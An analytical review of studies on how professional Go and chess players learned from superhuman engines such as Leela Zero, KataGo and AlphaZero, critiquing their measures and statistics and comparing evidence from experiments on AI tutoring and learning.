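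Leela Zero, a free program based on DeepMind's published methods, was released in October 2017. Anyone could now set up a position and see several candidate moves, each with a win rate (the engine's estimate of the chance of winning) and a predicted continuation. Tournament rules forbid such help during a game, so if professionals' moves improved, the players must have learned something beforehand.

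Three studies compare professionals' moves before and after these events. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, separated the effect of AlphaGo from that of Leela Zero. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, went back to 1950 and also asked whether players tried new moves. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared players of different ages and strengths. All three rest on the same quantity:

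gap = win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the player's move.

A gap of zero means that the player's move was as good as the engine's, in the engine's own judgement.

| Study | Moves analysed | Years | Part of the game | Engine used as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin, Kim and Kim | 1.36 million | 2014–2020 | Whole game | Leela Zero |
| Shin and colleagues | 5.86 million | 1950–2021 | First 60 moves | KataGo |
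| Choi and colleagues | 749,190 | 2015–2019 | Mainly the first 30 moves | Leela Zero |

### Seeing the moves and seeing the win rates

The 2021 study covered games by 357 Korean professionals, whose average gap was 3.52 percentage points a move. The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory. It fell clearly after Leela Zero came out, but only in each player's first 50 moves, or roughly the first 100 moves of a game. From each player's 51st move to the 140th, the curves for before and after Leela Zero overlap.

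Shin, Kim and Kim used military service to find a comparison group. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, and the group consisted of players who had gone without AI programs for at least six months because of their service. Their gap stayed roughly flat, while the gap for players with access shrank. Serving players entered at most one tournament a month, so their results are noisier and a real improvement would be harder to detect. They also missed ordinary practice and discussion with other professionals. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that Korean professionals were all improving for some reason unrelated to AI.

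The researchers conclude that players learned once they could observe the AI's "reasoning processes" as well as its actions. That term overstates what players saw, which was a list of candidate moves with win rates and continuations. As the Qxd5 puzzle showed, an engine can supply all of these without explaining the purpose of the move. Players could also use Leela Zero to analyze any position they liked, as often as they liked, which they couldn't do with AlphaGo's published games.

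Karlsson, an essayist, suggests that players may have improved because open programs let them absorb a huge number of good moves, which is nearly the opposite of learning from visible reasoning. The timing of the improvement fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give one group of players only the best move for any position they asked about, and give another group the win rates and continuations as well.

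### How much better the moves became

Choi and colleagues measured the improvement in the opening. Before February 2017, professionals fell short of the engine by an average of 2.47 points per move over the first 30 moves of a game. Afterwards the gap was 0.76 points, or about 30 percent, smaller. Serious errors, which lose at least ten points, became about a third less common. Crazy Stone, an earlier program far weaker than professionals, had produced no such improvement in 2015, so having a computer to practise against wasn't enough by itself.

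Their starting date of February 2017 is open to question. They chose it because, by their account, an update that month made Leela, an older program than Leela Zero, the first public program stronger than any human. But the Go teacher Vazquez Nuñez (2026), in *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, describes a version of Leela from that period as only about as strong as the top European players. The improvement was also gradual, starting at 0.22 points in the first quarter after the update and growing by about 0.12 points each quarter. Players may have needed time to learn from the updated program, or they may have learned little until Leela Zero arrived.

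Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Their win rate against older opponents also rose from 53.1 to 58.5 percent, although a regression that allows for other differences puts the rise at 2.4 percentage points. The win rate is better evidence of real improvement than the other figures because it doesn't depend on an engine's evaluations. The other figures may be circular, since players who train with a program tend to adopt its evaluations, including any mistaken ones. However, players can also win more games by memorising openings.

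Shin and colleagues found that the quality of opening moves changed comparatively little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. They also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game. Before AI, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

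Professionals' moves improved most where there was no earlier game to follow. This may be because they understood the game better and could apply that understanding to unfamiliar positions. But a player may already have studied a move that appears in no earlier game, so the improvement could also mean that professionals had prepared better surprise moves at home with an engine.

### Could memorised openings explain the gains?

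Shin and colleagues tested in five ways whether players were only copying the AI's moves. They removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and the remaining moves still improved. They looked separately at later moves, because 99 percent of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21, and found gains up to move 50. Replies made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's choice also improved. Players left the record earlier than before even when the researchers counted only new moves that KataGo would not have chosen. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the record, as if people had known them before 2016, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

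These tests would be persuasive in chess, but *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a reanalysis by a Go teacher, argues that they rest on a misunderstanding of how people memorise Go. Early in a game, play is mostly in the corners and along the sides. Players can learn a sequence for one corner and use it whatever has happened elsewhere, so the whole-board position may be new by move 21 even though each corner is familiar. Someone who knows ten corner sequences can combine them into 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 different boards, without counting the different orders in which the corners can be filled.

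The same objection applies to the replies after an opponent's departure. The opponent may have left KataGo's preferred line by choosing another well-known corner sequence, and engines readily show the best answer to inferior moves. A player whose move didn't match KataGo's first choice could have memorised its second choice, or Leela Zero's first choice. And 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, probably a small part of what professionals had explored at home. So the tests rule out memorising whole games, but not memorising corner sequences.

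Professionals have adopted a common set of corner patterns. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, examined nearly 70,000 games from 2003 to 2021 and defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The four most common patterns used to account for 8 to 13 percent of cases, but their share rose to as much as 37 percent after 2017. One pattern that professionals had almost never played before reached 18.7 percent. The sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to a move from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

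Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on the later stages of the game, for which they could not prepare. This is consistent with memorising, but a player who had studied a pattern until it made sense would also play it quickly.

The strongest players converged the most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that the best players can work out why the AI's patterns are good, since the AI does not explain them. They may be right, but a higher rate of adoption doesn't show it, because top players may simply prepare more thoroughly. In the same team's study of move quality, the top tenth reduced their gap by up to 44.8 percent and the weakest fifth by up to 49.3 percent, so more copying of the popular patterns did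 not come with a larger gain.

Games between two young players improved more than games between two old ones. This is further evidence of learning from AI, as Choi and colleagues say, but it is also what one would expect if much of the learning was by rote, since two players who have memorised the same lines will stay in them for longer. Understanding should help at least as much against an opponent who plays something unexpected.

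### The later stages of the game

Memorising becomes much less useful as the game goes on, so the middle of the game is the better place to look for understanding. In the Korean data, the gap narrowed until about move 100, counting both players' moves, and few people could have memorised complete answers that far. Vazquez Nuñez's claim that all the improvement comes before move 60, while players can still imitate memorised AI play, is therefore a little too strong.

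The comparison by age allows a rough check. Young players' extra gain was 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. If all of it had come in the first 30, the average over 180 would have been

0.203 × 30/180 = 0.034.

The reported figure of 0.050 is higher than 0.034, and taken literally it implies that about a third of the total extra gain came after move 30. Chance could account for a difference this small, and the opening supplied most of the gain either way.

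Players could have improved somewhat later in the game even if the average gap there stayed flat. Win rates follow an S-shaped curve, so a mistake lowers a player's win rate most when the game is even. On a curve like the one Lichess uses for chess, a mistake that takes one player from 50 to 40 percent would take a player at 88 percent only down to 83. If both sides now play the opening better, more games should still be even at move 100, and equally bad mistakes will then produce a larger gap, which could offset any improvement in the moves themselves.

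Professionals may also be playing harder positions. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how far the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. On this measure, professionals since 2016 have kept more of the board unsettled at once than those of 2000 to 2015. The rise began around 2008, years before AlphaGo, so modern AI can't be the whole cause. In balanced positions, humans' error rate still climbs through the late middlegame, while the engines' stays low. Making as many mistakes as before in more complicated positions would be a kind of improvement, but the same pattern would appear if players had copied openings that lead to complications they can't fully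 handle.

### Why agreement with an engine settles little

Researchers often count how many of a player's moves match the engine's first choice. Choi and colleagues found that matches became more frequent after 2017, which is good evidence that players learned from AI. It says little about how they learned. Let c be the share of positions in which a player has memorised the engine's move, and s the rate at which the player finds it in all the others. Then

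match rate = c + (1 − c) × s.

Many combinations of memorising the engine's moves and finding them independently can produce the same match rate. Live in the Future reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, matches the engine on 37.5 percent of his moves, against an average of 28.5 percent for professionals. He could be much better than they are at finding the engine's move himself, or he could have memorised more. If memorisation explains the whole difference, he needs to have memorised the engine's move in an additional 13 percent or so of positions, which is about 14 moves a game at the Korean data's average of 108 moves a player. The match rate alone can't rule this out, though nobody who has watched him play would believe that memorisation accounts for his whole advantage.

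Understanding can even lower the match rate when a player sees the point of the engine's move but prefers an easier one, like move B in the chess example. Players also match the engine easily when a position has only one sensible move.

A better measure would compare a player's gap just before and just after the game moves beyond what the player has studied. To do this, researchers would need professionals' private study files. Choi and colleagues could not even obtain data on how much each player used AI, so they used age and nationality as proxies.

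### How players describe their study

Players' own accounts fill part of this gap. Shin Jin-seo spends more than 70 percent of his training time with KataGo, according to ABC 17 News. In interviews that Choi and colleagues quote, he describes reviewing positions against the program's win rates. Players used to replay their games together and argue about which move had been the mistake. Shin says that open AI programs made this discussion "almost meaningless", because the win rate identifies the mistake at once. But the win rate doesn't show why the move was wrong, and players had to give each other reasons in those discussions.

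In his autobiography, quoted in Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*, he warns that following only the blue spots, which mark KataGo's first choices, limits a player's study. He says real study with AI means imagining and calculating moves beyond its recommendations. According to a reader's comment on Karlsson's essay, the professional Michael Redmond does something similar on his video streams, where he explores the AI's variations at length and relates them to similar positions from his own experience. Both men use the engine to check or provoke their own analysis, which should give them practice at changing a position and working out what follows.

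Other players say that even this kind of study reaches a limit. In Michelle Kim's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), a top player also named Kim says that the AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension", and that learning from it relies less on rational thought. She may be developing a sound feel for good moves that she can't put into words. That would count as partial understanding if it carried over to new positions. Jiuheng He, who has played since childhood, told the reporters that there is "no more dialogue" with an opponent who uses AI, because he can't follow the AI's logic.

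Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, is the best-known critic. He told Kim that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art. His objection is partly about the game's purpose, so a player could accept it and still think that AI makes people stronger. The Asia Business Daily's *A Decade After AlphaGo... Lee Sedol and Lee Changho* reports that he and another former champion, Lee Changho, said at a public event in 2026 that understanding answers matters more as AI gets better at finding them. Gu Li, who has won eight world titles, puts more emphasis on technique, telling Global Times, "We all need to learn from AI."

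These players cannot easily judge how much they have understood, because a good move often looks obvious once they have seen it. Vazquez Nuñez saw this among amateurs at an online Go school, where by the teacher's estimate about half the students had used AI in at least one practice game. Many of those students felt that they were still making the decisions and developing their own ideas. People who checked a suspicious game with their own engine tended to conclude that the AI's move had been the natural one. These are one teacher's impressions, mostly of people who were cheating, and professionals have much more knowledge to connect a new move with. But even for professionals, recognising a good move is a different skill from finding one, and reviewing games with the answer on the screen mainly exercises recognition.

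Players' moves are more informative when they have no answer on the screen. In a team match at the 2023 Asian Games, Shin was ahead of his Chinese rival Ke Jie when Ke invaded his territory, and the game came to depend on whether Ke's large group would survive. On move 127, Shin added a stone to a group that Ke could capture, making it five stones in a compact shape. Ke could take all five, but Shin could then play on the key point of the space they left and kill the whole invading group. According to Go Magic, Shin recalled that the AI had not foreseen the move and that its estimate swung entirely to his side after he played it. He can't have been copying a recommendation, so the move shows how well he calculates, though he may owe that skill to the hard problems his father set him as a child.

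In 2026 Shin played three exhibition games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz's *go lives* describes as roughly one extra move at the start. He lost the first and won the other two. Three games is a small sample, and he could have prepared for the handicap with the same program. But a prepared opening could only have preserved his initial lead, which he then had to defend for the rest of the game against an opponent that finds better moves than he does.

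## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters

Go professionals had to work out the ideas behind an engine's moves from the moves themselves and the win rates beside them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and Oxford took a more direct approach in chess. They searched the internal calculations of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, for ideas that human players lack. Then they tested whether four of the world's best grandmasters could learn those ideas from examples.

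AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a chess position, computes layers of numbers called activations, and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to decide which lines to explore. Nobody programmed ideas such as king safety into AlphaZero, so if it uses them, they are somewhere in the activations.

In an earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network's activations. They trained simple models, called probes, to detect concepts such as material advantage, and found many close matches, although AlphaZero had not been trained on human games. However, a probe can only find a concept that someone has already defined. McGrath and colleagues also searched for patterns without labels, but Press and Golubev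 note that most of the patterns in the later layers have not been interpreted.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide in a different chess network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they recovered human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy from the network's early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent from deeper ones. The deeper layers may hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to read. They may also hold concepts that people have no name for, the kind Schut and colleagues wanted to find.

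### Finding a concept without a name

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector, a list with one weight for each activation in a layer. They score how strongly the concept is present in a position by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.

The researchers started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61 percent against the weaker. The choice of move in these positions probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in its training. For each position, the search supplies the line AlphaZero preferred and several it rejected. If a concept motivates the preferred line, it should score higher on that line than on the rejected ones.

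Let z⁺(t) be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) the activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move j. The researchers look for the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T − 5,

where T is the length of the line. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, so the concept depends on relatively few activations. If the point of a line is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. Taken literally, a vector of zeros satisfies every condition, so a working version has to demand that the preferred line win by some margin.

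An invented example with three activations and a margin of 1 shows why the researchers use several rejected lines. Each number below is the activation on the preferred line minus the activation on a rejected one:

| Activation | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | −3 | 1 |

With only the first comparison, the solution with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, is −1/3 on C, since −1/3 × −3 = 1. On the second comparison, that weight favours the rejected line. The smallest solution that works for both is a weight of 1/2 on B. Each extra comparison makes it harder to mistake an accidental difference for a concept. But the layers the researchers searched have 16,384 activations each, which leaves many chances for accidental differences, and they acknowledge that some of their vectors applied only to a single position.

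Once they had a vector, they looked for other positions whose preferred and rejected lines satisfied the same inequalities. They called these positions prototypes and used them as teaching material. The method does not describe the concept in words.

### Two filters

Before teaching any concepts to grandmasters, Schut and colleagues filtered them, first by testing whether a weaker network could learn each one. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing the latest one that agreed with the finished program's top move in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained the student to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

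The student quickly learned the concepts that passed. After going through a small set of prototypes 50 times, it played the test positions as well as a version of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of self-play training. Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

The students that trained on a concept's prototypes also improved on random positions, and by more than the students that trained on random positions. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the prototypes may be good training material in general as well as teaching one particular idea. The same could be true of the positions the grandmasters studied.

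The second filter tested whether the concept was new to people. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and compared the activations. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and the human games along 7,857. The team then tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the k main directions in each set of games:

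novelty = error with k human directions − error with k AlphaZero directions.

A concept passed if its novelty was positive for every value of k the researchers tried. This filter eliminated 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2 percent of the original vectors survived both filters.

A concept that is rare in human games may still be familiar to grandmasters, who may avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective and hard to establish without a description of the concept. They argue that a combination of familiar ideas can still be new. That seems right, but it means the term "superhuman knowledge" somewhat overstates some of what they found.

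### The grandmasters' puzzles

The four players all held or had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first stage, they solved four puzzles for each concept without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines. In the third, they solved four new puzzles for each concept, again without help. The researchers asked the players to write down their thinking at each stage, and never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to.

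In one of the first-stage puzzles, White is to play move nine. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that brings a bishop (B) towards the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, and after 9...h6 its bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

AlphaZero's line continues

10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4.

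Black castles (O-O), the players exchange pieces on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black's knight then moves to g4, which opens a diagonal from Black's bishop to the queen. White takes the knight with a pawn instead of saving the queen. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen, worth nine points, for a bishop, a knight and a pawn, worth seven.

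According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better because the bishop provoked Black's pawn to h6, which leaves Black's king vulnerable. White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7. A player who remembers only 9.Bg5 has learned to move a bishop out and back, but one who understands the move can say when the queen sacrifice works and would refuse to play it after 9.Be3, which does not provoke the pawn.

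In another puzzle for the same concept, White plays 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice the pawn in front of White's king. The grandmaster missed this one too. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the player explained that the queen keeps a black knight out of e4, protects the pawn on f4 and will be better placed if White later pushes the b-pawn, but called the plan "not natural". The explanation is reasonable for this move, but it doesn't show whether the player could have found another move like it.

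The two puzzles look quite different, and the researchers admit that the connection may not be obvious. They describe both solutions as quiet moves that improve a piece and prepare an unusual long-term sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

Players also described puzzles as "very complicated", and one wrote that an idea was "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution. Schut and colleagues think human players have strong expectations about which ideas suit which positions. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. It also searches for the best play against any opponent, while people often choose moves to exploit an opponent's weaknesses or lack of time.

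### What the scores show

All four players did better on the new puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The journal prints 7 of 15 for the last player, but the gain of six percentage points printed beside it matches 7 of 16. Altogether, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) before and 24 of 52 (46 percent) after.

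The design has two strengths as a test of understanding. The third-stage puzzles were new, so remembering AlphaZero's moves from the second stage wouldn't have solved them. And according to Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. That makes a lucky guess less likely to score, but someone still had to judge the reasoning, and the researchers say their own descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete.

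The numbers are small, however. The last player gained only one puzzle, and the first player accounts for five of the eleven gained. The players' final scores were also closer together than their first ones, as would be expected if some players had been unlucky at the start. Randomly assigning puzzles to the two stages prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with four puzzles per concept, one stage can easily be harder by chance.

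Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error is too small to fit their other figures. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average implies a total gain of eleven puzzles, and the two falls lost at least two, so the eight rises must add up to at least thirteen. Even if those rises were as equal as possible, the standard error would be about 0.32. The average would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so some improvement is likely, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12. Simply counting eight rises against two falls gives even weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11 percent of the time.

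The researchers reply that hardly anyone plays at this level, that each puzzle takes a long time, and that they preferred to try many concepts because they could not know in advance which ones people could learn. They call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one. Later papers sometimes describe the result less cautiously. For example, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) lists "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans" among the findings of earlier work.

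The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the number of players, because adding players would not fix it. By the third stage, the players had seen a dozen or more of AlphaZero's answers. They knew that the solution was probably a quiet move or an odd sacrifice, and that their first idea was probably wrong. A player could use that knowledge to solve several more puzzles without learning any of the concepts.

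Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but answer that top players routinely look for unobvious ideas and are arguably harder to prime than weaker players. That is plausible, but these players missed three quarters of the first puzzles, so they had plenty to gain from knowing what sort of move to look for. The human study lacked the comparison used in the experiment with the student networks. A future study could show a second group of grandmasters AlphaZero's lines for puzzles from other concepts, then give both groups the same new puzzles. If the groups improved equally, the players would have learned something about AlphaZero's style but not the particular concepts.

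*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a standard called ultra-strong machine learning, which requires a program to communicate what it has learned in a form that measurably improves people's performance beyond what they could achieve otherwise. Comparing the same players before and after they study AlphaZero's lines can't establish this, since a world-class player may also improve through several hours of hard analysis. To check for that, a third group could spend the same time on the first puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines.

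Another weakness is that the study counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is far stronger than any grandmaster, so its move is usually best, but players got no credit for a different move that was almost as good or that would be easier to follow up against a human. Scores could therefore rise because players had become better at predicting AlphaZero, even if their moves were no stronger. Using Stockfish to measure how much worse each answer is than the best move would address much of this problem, as the gap measure does in the Go studies.

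The researchers also didn't retest the players weeks later, so the gains may have been brief. They published the puzzles but withheld the players' individual answers for privacy, and AlphaZero is proprietary. Other researchers therefore can't rescore the original answers with a different engine, but they could give the puzzles to new players, with a control group and a delayed test.

### A controlled test with an easier idea

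An experiment with ordinary participants shows why a control group is useful. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) paid 1,155 people to collect points by choosing ten moves through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid such losses, but a learning program discovered the strategy after practising on 1,000 networks.

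The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three members of the first generation were programs. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from, then watched and copied that player's moves. They didn't know whether they were copying a person or a program, and nobody gave them an explanation. Every network was new, so copying moves helped only if the player drew a general strategy from them.

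Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the strategy. People in nine of the 15 groups that had started with programs were still using it in the last generation, by which time three generations in a row had learned only from other people. Between 30 and 50 percent of the players in each generation of the mixed groups also described the strategy in writing, compared with almost none in the all-human groups. This is good evidence that people can work out the reason behind a machine's moves. But the advantage shrank as people passed the strategy on, from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the last.

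The strategy here is much simpler than AlphaZero's concepts. It can be stated in one sentence, and players could see from the scores that it worked. A grandmaster who has studied 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 has no one-sentence strategy to remember, and the advantage in those positions may take many moves to appear.

### Finding words for machine concepts

A player who has no name or description for one of AlphaZero's concepts can pass it on only by showing the examples. Schut and colleagues tried to relate the concept behind the two puzzles to familiar ones by measuring how strongly their vectors were connected. They found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which give a rough idea of the subject, but both terms apply to a great many ordinary moves.

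*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), a position paper, proposed a way to teach language models new words for such concepts. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested it on Gemma, a small model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added one new word and adjusted only the numbers that represent it, until requests containing the word produced answers like their examples. Across seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, the new words moved the model's behaviour an average of 92 percent of the way to the examples.

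The model could also describe many of the words without ever having seen them defined. To test a description, the researchers replaced the word in the request with it and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. Full descriptions scored 83 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for the model's first one-word synonym.

One of those synonyms shows a limit of this check. For a word that produced one-sentence answers, Gemma gave the synonym "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median response of another Google model, Gemini, from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief", so a description can work well on machines but mean almost nothing to a person. The researchers could notice this because they already knew what the word was supposed to mean. Nobody would know that for a concept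 from AlphaZero, so researchers would have to check whether people play better after reading the description.

A conversation might teach a concept better than a single description. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a version of AlphaZero, built on a language model, that teaches a concept called "super_chess_37". It would track what the player already understands, set puzzles slightly beyond that level and answer questions. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. In the bishop puzzle, a player could then test the queen sacrifice with the pawn on h7, which would be much closer to studying the reason for the move.

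The chess tutor is only a proposal. Kim and colleagues warn that such teaching would be hard to evaluate because each conversation depends on both the learner and the program. The teaching also relies on a cooperative model, so they consider other methods more suitable when a model may be deceptive.

Other researchers have tried to make written chess commentary reflect an engine's concepts. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) introduced a method that identifies the concepts a chess program focuses on and uses them to guide a language model. The version that Press and Golubev tested ranks 21 familiar concepts found in the engine Leela Chess Zero and gives the top five to the language model. When a knight moved to e4 in a 1980 game by Anatoly Karpov, the resulting commentary pointed to a centralised knight, which is accurate but also true of many bad knight moves.

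This commentary scored 5.1 percent on Press and Golubev's transfer measure, compared with 3.1 percent for the same language model without help. BinProp, their method of testing proposed ideas on 200,000 positions first, scored 29.6 percent. The comparison somewhat favours BinProp because it produces short tests that a computer can run, whereas the language model had to translate the commentary into that form. Cui and colleagues found a similar weakness when they gave language models the correct concepts for a chess puzzle, such as "fork" or "king safety". The models still had to find the moves, and they usually played little better than without the concepts.

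BinProp keeps an idea only if it holds more often in winning positions than in losing ones. Being ahead in material, for example, holds in 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones. To explain a move, the method selects ideas that are useful in general and also separate the positions after that move from those after the alternative move. Sets of ideas with higher transfer scores more often matched Stockfish's choice of the better of two continuations, so the score seems to track real chess knowledge.

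People can read every idea that BinProp finds, but many are already in chess textbooks. Most of the eight language models produced material advantage and the value of having two bishops. A few ideas were stranger, such as counting material only in a central block of squares, and it isn't obvious that a player should learn them. By contrast, Schut and colleagues selected concepts for being new but could not fully describe them. The titled players in Press and Golubev's study only compared explanations, so it is still unknown whether studying BinProp's ideas would help anyone find better moves.

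## How the form of engine help changes what is learned

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines had to attempt each puzzle alone before they saw the answer, and they wrote down their thinking before and after seeing it. Ordinary study with an engine requires much less, because the best move appears as soon as the player loads a position. But the player could also keep the engine off until stuck, commit to a move before switching it on, or try to explain the engine's move before going on to the next position. These methods leave more of the thinking to the player, even though the engine recommends the same move.

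To compare these forms of help, researchers have to test people after taking the help away. Much of the best evidence comes from school mathematics, logic puzzles and law, so applying it to grandmasters requires some care.

### Being shown the answer

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with about fifty classes and four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. Others used a version that gave hints without giving away the answer, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* describes it. The rest practised without AI, and everyone then took a test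 without it. Setting the scores of the pupils who had no AI at 100 gives:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Test score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 227 | About 100 |

The hints more than doubled pupils' practice scores, yet those pupils learned no more than the ones who worked alone. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were a great success. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that the trial did not detect a loss in the hint group, which suggests but does not establish that the design prevented one. The pupils could not be relied on to notice the problem themselves, since those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication.

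GPT-4 makes mistakes in mathematics, so wrong answers may have caused some of the harm. Chess engines rarely have this problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) largely prevented such mistakes by giving their assistant, GPT-5, the correct solution to every problem in advance. In their second experiment, 585 adults solved three easy fraction problems alone and then 11 more, with or without the assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three final problems. People who had used it solved 71 percent of these, against 77 percent in the control group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, which most researchers would call small.

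The first experiment found a larger difference, 0.45 standard deviations, but it excluded only people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and a weak participant could pass that test by copying the assistant's answers. The second experiment instead screened people on problems they had solved alone. Even then, nobody's pay depended on correct answers, so some people may have stopped trying when the assistant was taken away. The results show that people got less out of the practice, but a 15-minute session can't show that they lost a skill they already had.

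Liu and colleagues also asked the people with the assistant how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | Number of people | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% |
| Control group, no assistant | 277 | 77% |

People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results are not a reliable ranking of the forms of help. Those who never used it practised in much the same way as the control group and still scored 12 points higher. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, although the three easy problems at the start had not shown this. The people who took answers scored 12 points below the control group, and much of that gap could also reflect who they were. The six-point gap between the full groups is more trustworthy because the researchers assigned people to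 them at random.

People can also learn from answers they are given. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites a study of call-centre workers who used an AI assistant. When the assistant was down, they still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived. Some of that improvement must come from ordinary experience, but the workers don't seem to have lost skill. They see the same few problems repeatedly, so remembering an answer is often enough. Chess players can rely on remembered answers only while a game follows their preparation.

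### Asking for help when stuck

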